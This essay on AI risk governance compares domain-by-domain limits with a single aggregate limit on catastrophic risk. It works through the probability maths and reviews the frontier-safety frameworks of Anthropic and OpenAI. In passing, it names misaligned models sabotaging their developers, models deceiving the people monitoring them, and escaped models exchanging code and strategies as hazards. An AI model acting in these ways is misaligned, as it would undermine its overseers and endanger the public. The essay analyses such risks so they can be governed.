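# Separate limits for each hazard or one total limit on catastrophic AI risk

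## What a limit on catastrophic AI risk covers

A limit on catastrophic AI risk is the highest chance of very large harm from AI systems that a society, a regulator or a company is prepared to accept. Setting one has become a practical matter because developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, now publish frameworks for managing such harm, and some laws refer to those frameworks. These frameworks and laws usually sort possible catastrophes into hazard domains, which are groups of harm scenarios that specialists treat together. Common domains are biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy (models acting outside human control).

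Suppose a regulator wants to put a number on the acceptable risk. It can set a domain limit for each of these four domains, allowing a one in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe in each. Or it can set an aggregate limit, a single limit on the combined risk from all the domains in scope, of one in 1,000 per year. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrative.) Under the four domain limits, the yearly chance of some catastrophe can come close to four in 1,000, and the regulator has accepted that figure even if nobody discussed it.

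### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Both kinds of limit are risk thresholds, which set the likelihood and severity of harm that people will accept. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that serve as a proxy for risk and trigger extra safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen, it will release the model only with stronger filters.

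Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Their example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these refer directly to harm, but harder to check. They therefore recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

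Risk is harder to measure than ability. A developer can measure an ability by giving the model several hundred tasks and counting how many it completes. To estimate the yearly risk of a biological attack, the developer also has to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would turn to the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, how much its help would add to what they could find elsewhere, and how many people would die. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the historical record for rare and very severe events is sparse or empty, so expert judgement may have to fill the gap. In its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also gives the "nascent understanding of AI risk" as one reason thresholds are hard to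 establish.

People outside the companies are just as doubtful. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, quote a participant in a public consultation who objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". They also asked experts whether capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds, as the 2024 paper recommends. On a scale from −2 to 2, the mean rating was 0.70 among respondents from outside the private sector and −0.08 among those from the private sector. The private-sector group was small, so the gap should be interpreted with some caution, but experts clearly do not yet agree on the recommendation.

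Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out circumstances such as the number and skill of attackers. Capability thresholds also cannot be added together. A score on a virology test and a score on a set of hacking exercises have no common unit, so adding them would not show how likely a catastrophe is. Probabilities of harm above a common severity can be combined, so a total limit requires them, but they are the estimates that developers trust least. A company can use a separate capability threshold in each domain without estimating any of these probabilities.

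### What a limit has to specify

A figure such as one in 1,000 means little until whoever sets it has settled several other matters, including which harm counts. Deaths are the obvious measure for a pandemic and money for an attack on the banking system, but a regulator that uses a different measure in each domain can't add the risks together. A common solution is to count an event if it passes either of two thresholds. The developer xAI, for example, uses more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which implicitly equates one death with $10 million.

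The severity floor is the smallest harm that counts as catastrophic under the limit, and the limit's probability is meaningful only together with that floor. A limit of one in 1,000 a year is much stricter for events that kill at least 100 people than for events that kill at least 100,000. The floor can apply to a single event or to the year as a whole. Twenty attacks in one year that kill 100 people each would meet a floor of 1,000 deaths per year, but not a floor of 1,000 deaths per event.

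A limit on risk also applies to a period of time. A risk of one in 1,000 a year, held steady, comes to about one in 100 over a decade. Other industries use periods that suit their activity. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. AI models have no natural equivalent of the flight hour, and the calendar year is the usual choice.

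A limit may apply to each model, each developer or the whole industry, and the choice can greatly change how much total risk is allowed. If ten developers each keep to one in 1,000 a year, the risk from the whole industry can reach nearly one in 100. A limit on each model lets a developer raise its total risk by running more models. The limit must also have a scope, either a list of hazard domains or a statement that it covers every domain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found that developers typically monitor between two and four domains. An aggregate limit can cover the rest through a residual allowance, a part of the total that the regulator reserves for hazards that are not listed or not yet known.

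Koessler and colleagues add questions of territory (whose deaths count), causation (how close the link between model and harm must be) and marginal risk (the increase over some baseline). Their cybercrime example limits marginal risk. It is reasonable to limit the difference a model makes, but the result depends on the baseline, and if the baseline rises every year, the absolute risk can rise with it. Unconditional probabilities, meaning the chance that an event happens during the year, are easier to combine across domains than conditional ones. Combining "one in 1,000 if a terrorist group obtains the model" with "one in 1,000 if the model escapes its developer's control" also requires knowing how likely the theft and the escape are.

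With these matters settled, a complete domain limit might read:

> In any calendar year, the probability that one developer's models cause a biological event that kills 1,000 or more people must not exceed one in 1,000.

And a complete aggregate limit:

> In any calendar year, the probability that one developer's models cause at least one event of any kind that kills 1,000 or more people must not exceed one in 1,000.

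A total limit differs from separate limits mainly because it covers "at least one event of any kind". It therefore includes every pathway, meaning every sequence of steps from a model's capability or behaviour to a harm, and it counts an event once even if several pathways led to it. The developer must also consider common causes. If thieves copy a model and strip out its safeguards, that one failure raises the biological, chemical and cyber risk together, and a team that watches only one of these domains may miss the increase in the other two.

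### Type of risk and total tolerance

Koessler and colleagues treat the question of how much a single limit should cover as a choice of "type of risk". A regulator can group risks by harm, with one limit on deaths and another on economic damage, or by domain, with one limit on biological risk and another on cyber risk. A limit on deaths already combines several domains, because it covers a pandemic, a gas attack and a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, but it excludes a financial collapse that kills nobody. A cyber limit can cover the hospital attack and also the financial collapse, if a cyberattack caused it, but not the pandemic.

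They hold that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, however the scenarios are grouped. If a regulator splits a cyber limit of one in 1,000 a year into separate limits for attacks on power grids, hospitals and water supplies, and sets each at one in 1,000, the permitted risk roughly triples even though no model has become safer or more dangerous. To keep the permitted risk where it was, the regulator has to lower each of the narrower limits. Similarly, the four domain limits of one in 1,000 are too loose for anyone who thinks one in 1,000 is the right limit for catastrophe of any kind.

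Under this rule, the regulator tightens a limit when its scope shrinks, but the rule doesn't specify by how much. Giving each hazard an equal share is one option, though perhaps a poor one if cyberattacks are much more likely than chemical attacks.

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, start from a total. They define risk tolerance as "the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". They say regulators should set it by a democratic process, and developers should state their own until regulators do. They compare the tolerance to a budget, in which a developer may "spend" risk up to the total and divide it among different capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding might allocate more to cyber misuse, leaving less for other risks. For each part of the budget, risk modelling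 pairs a level of capability with the protection required at that level. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

Alongside the aggregate definition, the same paper says that developers may set thresholds by domain, measured in economic damage for cyber risks and in casualties for biological ones. One of its sample tolerances, a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, limits only one kind of scenario. The budget comparison partly reconciles the two ideas, since a total can be divided into parts. But dollars and deaths can't be added into one total, and the paper offers only expert input, expected benefits and strategic priorities as a basis for the division. The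 definition also concerns what society accepts from AI systems, while the budget belongs to a developer. If each of several developers treated society's whole tolerance as its own budget, society would get several times the risk it had agreed to.

Later work by members of both groups has defined the terms more precisely but has not settled the choice between separate limits and one total. Schuett, a co-author of the 2024 paper, led the survey, which ran in September and October 2024. It keeps the definition of a risk threshold and widens that of a capability threshold to include the safeguards adequate for that level of ability. Of the 98 statements put to the 166 experts, "there should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks" was the third least popular, with a mean of −0.67, and about one in ten respondents said they did not know. Different risk thresholds for different harms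 drew far more support. These results are weaker evidence for separate limits than they appear, because the questionnaire also asked about thresholds in two or more tiers, and some respondents may have read "single" as one level of severity rather than one limit across all domains. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether a total should sit above the separate limits.

Researchers at SaferAI have come to apply the idea to individual developers and individual domains. Stelling and colleagues, including Campos and Papadatos, describe risk tolerance as the maximum risk that a developer will accept, and they grade companies on whether they define one for each risk. A developer may set the same tolerance for every domain or different ones. In a 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues, again including Papadatos, treat the overall judgement as an unsolved problem. They say that developers' frameworks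 tend to judge each risk separately and often leave out, or only imply, how to combine the results. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### Three designs

A regulator or a company can therefore choose domain limits only, an aggregate limit only, or both. A comparison is fair only if the designs permit a similar total risk, because four limits of one in 1,000 allow more total risk than a single one. The table uses a total of one in 1,000 a year. The first design gives each of the four domains a quarter of that total. The second sets only the total, which also covers unlisted hazards. The third keeps the total and caps any one domain at half of it.

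| Illustrative case (risk per 1,000 per year: biological, chemical, cyber, autonomy, unlisted) | Total | Domain limits only (0.25 each) | Aggregate limit only (1.0) | Both (1.0, and 0.5 per domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 | Within | Within | Within |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.7 | Over (cyber) | Within | Within |
| 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.95 | Over (biological) | Within | Over (biological) |
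| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.1 | Within | Over | Over (total) |

The totals assume that no event belongs to two domains. Domain limits alone reject the second developer, even though its total risk is the lowest of the four. They accept the last developer, whose total is the highest, because nobody set a limit for the hazard that pushed its total over the limit. Domain limits are easier to administer, though, because biologists can judge the biological risk and security engineers the cyber risk without waiting for each other's numbers.

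With only an aggregate limit, the developer can cut risk wherever that is cheapest. The United States takes a similar approach to rocket launches, setting one ceiling on the combined risk to the public from debris, toxic release and blast. But an aggregate limit also allows the third case, in which nearly the whole allowance goes to biological risk. A serious error in the biological risk estimate would then make the total useless.

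The combined design covers both the concentrated risk and the unlisted one, but it requires every estimate that the other two designs require. It has a precedent in Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which Koessler and colleagues cite. Under that article, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must bring both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to an acceptable level. The article doesn't set a numerical limit for either.

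## What developers' frameworks limit today

Anthropic and OpenAI both manage catastrophic risk one hazard domain at a time, and neither sets a limit on the total risk. Their frameworks resemble the design with domain limits only, except that they rely on capability thresholds and give no figure for the risk the company will accept in any domain.

### Domains and triggers

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds:

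- Known chemical and biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: the model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.
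- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry provide an argument rather than follow a fixed list of controls. For known weapons, the developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the model or steal it. Anthropic's own plan is narrower. For example, it promises to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and bug bounties to counter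 misuse for known weapons.

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful developers. It now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead in building a model that crosses the automated research threshold, though it says it may pause in others.

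Anthropic's list of threats does not include cyberattacks. Its risk reports must cover at least the four listed threats, so they can also cover cyber risk, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold at which it must act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. When OpenAI introduced this version, it moved persuasion out of the framework and named several areas it would study without setting thresholds, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological hazards.

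In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All but manipulation have three tiers of capability. OpenAI (2026) describes its older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an application of it to specific legal duties. Nuclear weapons and manipulation are risk categories only in the newer framework. A total computed from one framework's list would therefore leave out hazards on the other.

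OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but on September 1 OpenAI was still judging its newest model against the 2025 thresholds.

| Framework | Domains with thresholds | What a threshold triggers | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | The company's planned safeguards, and a recommendation that every developer argue its models are safe | An overall assessment every three to six months, with no limit |
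| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | None |

### Whether the companies add up the risks

Anthropic comes closer to a total than OpenAI does. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Covering these models together closes the loophole left by limits on each model. For each threat, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports quantify risk across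 all deployed models.

The policy provides no method for deriving the overall assessment from the separate ones, and it sets no limit on overall risk. Instead, the chief executive and a designated officer weigh risks against benefits, so a large enough expected benefit can justify almost any risk. By contrast, under an aggregate limit of one in 1,000 a year, a model that raised the total risk to two in 1,000 would exceed the limit however useful it was.

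Adding the four assessments together would also be difficult, because the thresholds refer to different kinds of outcome. The threshold for novel weapons concerns events on the scale of a pandemic. The one for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe later, perhaps by years. The research threshold measures the pace of AI development, which isn't a harm. Anthropic includes it partly because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Automated research therefore can't be added as a fourth risk, since much of its effect is to increase the other three.

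At that research threshold, Anthropic also switches from grouping risks by hazard to grouping them by who might cause the harm. It recommends that a developer show that no user, not even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, that malicious employees won't gain significant help, and that its models are unlikely to cause such harm on their own. These recommendations cover a catastrophic cyberattack even though the policy has no cyber threshold, so their scope is close to that of an aggregate limit. But "significantly more likely" is not a number, and a developer could satisfy the recommendation for each group of people while the small increases in risk added up.

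OpenAI already produces some of the estimates that a total limit would require. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. But it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category and applying safety margins, and it publishes no rule for combining the estimates. Unless the safety margins account for combined risk, a model just below a higher tier in all three categories passes in the same way as a model just below in one category and far below in the other two.

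Anthropic wants external reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk, but since July 2026 its policy has made clear that it may divide the unredacted report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them reads each part. For example, a biologist can examine the section on weapons while a security specialist examines the section on sabotage. Each section probably gets a better reading that way, but the company can complete the process without any one reviewer seeing all the evidence.

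### Two releases

In February 2026, under the previous version of its policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The policy required an assessment of misalignment risk only for models that had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

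This was a sensible response to doubt about the threshold, and it informed the public better than a verdict alone would have. But it produced a yes-or-no finding about research ability and an assessment of the chance that a model might undermine its users, and these two results can't be added together. Neither would show whether Opus 4.6 had raised Anthropic's total risk, by how much, or whether safer results in one domain had made up for worse ones in another.

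OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case, because it reached the highest level, Critical, in one domain, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. It had reached that view the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. By September 1 it had run further evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was the first to meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

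As OpenAI had intended, the threshold led it to strengthen cyber safeguards in response to a finding about cyber capability, while it was still unsure. But the finding didn't affect how much biological risk the company could accept from the same model. Suppose that the safeguards brought Astra's cyber risk down to 0.4 in 1,000 a year, that OpenAI considered this acceptable, and that the previous model's cyber risk had been 0.2 in 1,000 a year. If nothing else changed, the total risk would rise by 0.2 in 1,000 a year. Unlike OpenAI's present framework, an aggregate limit would require the company to show that it had room for the increase or to reduce another risk to make room.

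Some of the new safeguards probably reduce more than one risk. OpenAI lists alignment and monitoring among its preparations, along with robustness against cyber abuse, and Constantin says the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. If that monitoring also catches a model acting outside its instructions, it lowers the risk of losing control as well as the risk of a cyberattack. A company that sets each domain's safeguards separately may overlook this benefit, or may rely on the same safeguard in two domains without noticing that its failure would affect both.

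Whether a model requires stronger safeguards also depends on which domains a company chooses to cover. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards because of Astra's hacking ability, but that ability alone wouldn't cross any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

### Severity floors in frameworks and law

The companies don't agree on how bad an event must be to count. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It deliberately gives no number of deaths, and it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses,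 from a single incident. A biological attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would count under OpenAI's legal framework but not under its Preparedness Framework.

The lower floor follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025). The Act counts serious injuries as well as deaths and sets the same floor for every kind of incident it covers, but it defines catastrophic risk partly by category. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Any other kind of incident falls outside the definition, even if it kills more than 50 people.

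A common floor makes a total possible, but a floor of 50 deaths or $1 billion equates one death with $20 million, calculated the same way as for xAI's thresholds. It also includes many events far smaller than a pandemic. Smaller events are usually more frequent, so the total might mostly reflect costly cyberattacks and be a poor guide to the chance of millions of deaths. The floor applies to each incident separately, so a series of smaller attacks would never reach it.

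The Act's definition contains no maximum probability, so it isn't a risk threshold. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them for breaking their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company's framework doesn't limit total risk, the state can hardly use that framework to enforce such a limit.

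### SaferAI's evaluation

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on Campos and colleagues' model of risk management. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company, they gave a score on every criterion, along with quotations, reasons and suggestions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

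Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depended on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess that level from its safeguards. They add that a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards, and they found several commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

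The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and a commitment earns credit whatever its quality. Grading involves judgement, and the organisation that did it also produced most of the benchmark. Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its legal framework after the evaluation, so the individual scores are out of date, but the criticism of vague wording still applies. Anthropic's current policy uses the test of whether people will become "significantly more likely" to cause harm, and OpenAI still refers to "acceptable levels" of risk.

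Companies may be vague to keep their freedom of action, but the work also seems hard, judging by the scores. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation, from Stelling and colleagues, is that companies can copy their governance from older industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be in development.

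### Why companies separate the domains

Each hazard requires its own tests. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Its tiers for cyber offence depend on whether a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, and its tiers for loss of control depend partly on whether a model can deceive the people monitoring it. OpenAI thinks pre-release tests are less useful for assessing manipulation and that monitoring how people use the model may work better. A company can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, matter as much as anything a model could explain.

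Judging these results also takes different experts. A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work but may not know whether its code contains a hidden flaw.

Safeguards depend on the source of the danger. To stop members of the public from getting help with a weapon, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests and answers. To prevent sabotage by a misaligned model, it recommends code review and restrictions on what the model can access inside the company. Filters on public products do little to prevent sabotage by a model that its own developer uses to write code. Engineers couldn't tell from a single score for the whole model which of these measures to strengthen.

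These are good reasons to test and protect each domain separately, but they don't show that a total limit is unnecessary, and domain-by-domain reasoning can miss risks that the domains share. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its standards for protecting models against theft. For weapons, it reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. For automated research, it was more concerned about sabotage by AI systems inside the company than about theft. Each argument is plausible within its own domain. But theft adds to the risk in both, and a developer that dismisses it as a minor contributor in each domain never has to estimate how much it contributes overall.

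## How separate limits add up

Four limits of one in 1,000 a year, one for each hazard domain, confine the total risk to a range without fixing it. The total depends on how often catastrophes in different domains fall in the same year. The range widens as a regulator or a company adds limits, and that can happen without anyone deciding to accept more risk. (The figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

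### The range of possible totals

Suppose the risk in each of the four domains (biological, chemical, cyber and autonomy) is exactly at its limit. In a million such years, each domain would have a catastrophe in about 1,000. The total risk would be lowest, at 0.001, if the four always happened in the same years, because only 1,000 years would contain any catastrophe. It would be highest, at 0.004, if no two ever happened in the same year, because 4,000 years would contain one.

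The same reasoning works for any number of domains, with yearly chances of catastrophe p₁, p₂ and so on. The total chance of at least one catastrophe in a year can't be lower than the largest p, because every catastrophe in the riskiest domain counts towards the total. It can't be higher than the sum of the p's, because the sum counts every year with a catastrophe at least once, and counts a year more than once if catastrophes in different domains coincide. This upper bound is called Boole's inequality.

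> largest p ≤ chance of at least one catastrophe ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The range of possible totals is narrow when one risk is much larger than the others. If the cyber risk is 0.002 and the other three are 0.0001 each, the total lies between 0.002 and 0.0023.

Getting a single figure takes an assumption, and the simplest is that the domains are independent, meaning that a catastrophe in one makes a catastrophe in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a year without a biological catastrophe is 1 − p₁. The chance of a year with no catastrophe at all is the product of four such terms, and subtracting it from 1 gives the total:

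> chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Four independent risks of 0.001 a year give a total risk of 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.003994. That is only six in a million below their sum, because two rare and independent events seldom happen in the same year. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so adding works well enough for risks this small. Coincidences matter more when the risks are large. Four independent risks of 10% give a total of 34.4%, not 40%.

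Real domains are unlikely to be fully independent. If they tend to fail together, the total falls from 0.003994 towards 0.001, but the bad years are worse because several catastrophes happen at once. Correcting for shared pathways can lower the total but can't raise it above the sum of the separate limits.

Regulators have used this kind of addition. Koessler and colleagues report that the US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for the risk from each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch. To simplify licensing, regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, slightly looser than the old total of 90 in a million.

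The formula for independent domains also works for successive years, if the risk in each year doesn't depend on what happened before. A risk of 0.4% a year becomes 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9%, over ten years and about 11% over thirty.

### Splitting a domain

Suppose a company used the three categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and limited the risk in each to 0.001 a year. Its total risk could then reach 0.003. If it split the category for biological and chemical risk in two, so that each group of specialists had its own limit, and set both limits at 0.001, the total could reach 0.004, a third more.

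A company might split biological and chemical risk into separate categories for good scientific reasons, without anyone trying to loosen the rules. Each specialist would see the same limit of one in 1,000 as before, but the two limits would now add up to two in 1,000. To prevent this increase, the company would have to divide the original limit between the two categories, for example 0.7 in 1,000 for biological risk and 0.3 in 1,000 for chemical risk.

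Adding a hazard that the company had ignored also raises the sum by 0.001, but it makes the rules stricter. If manipulation had no limit before, a limit of 0.001 is a new restriction. The old sum of 0.003 applied only to the listed hazards.

### More developers

Applying the limits to each developer separately multiplies the permitted total again. Five developers with four domain limits each have twenty limits in total. If every limit is 0.001 a year, the developers together are allowed to create a yearly risk of up to 0.02, or one in 50. The table shows how the total grows if the yearly risk equals the sum of the limits and the years are independent.

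| Illustrative arrangement, each limit 0.001 a year | Number of limits | Highest permitted total per year | The same over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one limit for everything | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0% |
| One developer, three domains | 3 | 0.003 | 3.0% |
| One developer, four domains | 4 | 0.004 | 3.9% |
| Five developers, four domains each | 20 | 0.02 | 18.3% |

Whether the actual risk grows in proportion to the number of developers depends on the hazard. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second model like it could double that probability. They add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make each more dangerous than it would be alone. In that case, the sum of the models' individual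 risks is still an upper bound on the total risk only if the estimate for each model includes the effect of the others.

Harm from ordinary accidents, such as bad medical advice, also tends to grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Harm from deliberate misuse may grow more slowly, because a terrorist who already gets good help from one model might gain little from another. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the second model to add no risk: attackers know about the first model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both. They call the first two conditions questionable. They consider the third unlikely because models with different strengths may be more useful together.

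In a discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that each frontier developer should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk, since there are between three and ten of them. A reply gives a case in which the total is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. This is a fair reason not to assume proportional shares, but the example uses probabilities so high that the total has little room to rise. If three independent developers each create a risk of 0.001, the third raises the total from about 0.002 to about 0.003, which is almost exactly a third of the total.

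### One release after another

The total can also grow over time if a developer judges each new model only by its marginal risk. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.0001 to the yearly risk of the model before it. Ten releases that each add 0.0001 would all pass, but together they would raise the yearly risk by 0.001, as much as a whole domain limit. Later releases could keep raising it, because the rule doesn't limit the total.

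In their review, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with different baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn that when the baseline moves, absolute risk may rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. They also think that comparing models with those of competitors can create a false sense of safety.

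Risk grows faster if the rule allows a percentage increase. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk is 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and nearly 11 times after twenty-five. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It objects especially to judging an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, against the developer's previous open-weights model. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it.

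Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. (Anthropic, one of the six, has since replaced the policy they examined.) OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stelling and colleagues marked down Google DeepMind's framework for letting the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

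OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but checking them requires detailed knowledge of another company's model and safeguards, which that company may keep secret. The conditions also leave "meaningfully" undefined. If five developers each decide that an extra 0.0002 of risk a year isn't meaningful, the total annual risk rises by 0.001.

Meta's 2025 framework tests whether a catastrophe would have occurred without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could both pass this test, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from the law. A worker spends his career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so its failure to protect him made no difference. Some courts would still hold every company liable.

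Marginal risk is still useful because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, it is easier to measure than absolute risk and shows what a particular decision would change. If an unprotected model already gives attackers everything they want, an expensive safeguard on a second model may prevent very little harm. Marginal risk becomes misleading when a company uses it as evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

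A fixed baseline avoids much of the drift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement to estimate the risk in each scenario without language models, then estimates how much the models add. Against this baseline, the tenth release in the example adds 0.001, not 0.0001. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and contrasts it with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they specify it. OpenAI's biological and chemical tests use a pre-AI baseline, the tools of 2021, but its clause on competitors allows a post-AI baseline.

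The choice can determine whether a framework covers a hazard. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for hazards where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If earlier AI models count as existing tools, a framework could stop covering a hazard simply because dangerous models had become common.

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. Under a principle known by its French initials as GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so repeated approvals can't raise the baseline risk. By contrast, AI developers' clauses on marginal risk permit small increases, which accumulate.

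### Probability and expected deaths

Adding probabilities treats every event that meets the severity floor alike. With a floor of 1,000 deaths, a 0.001 chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people uses up as much of a total limit as a 0.001 chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million, though few people would regard these risks as equal.

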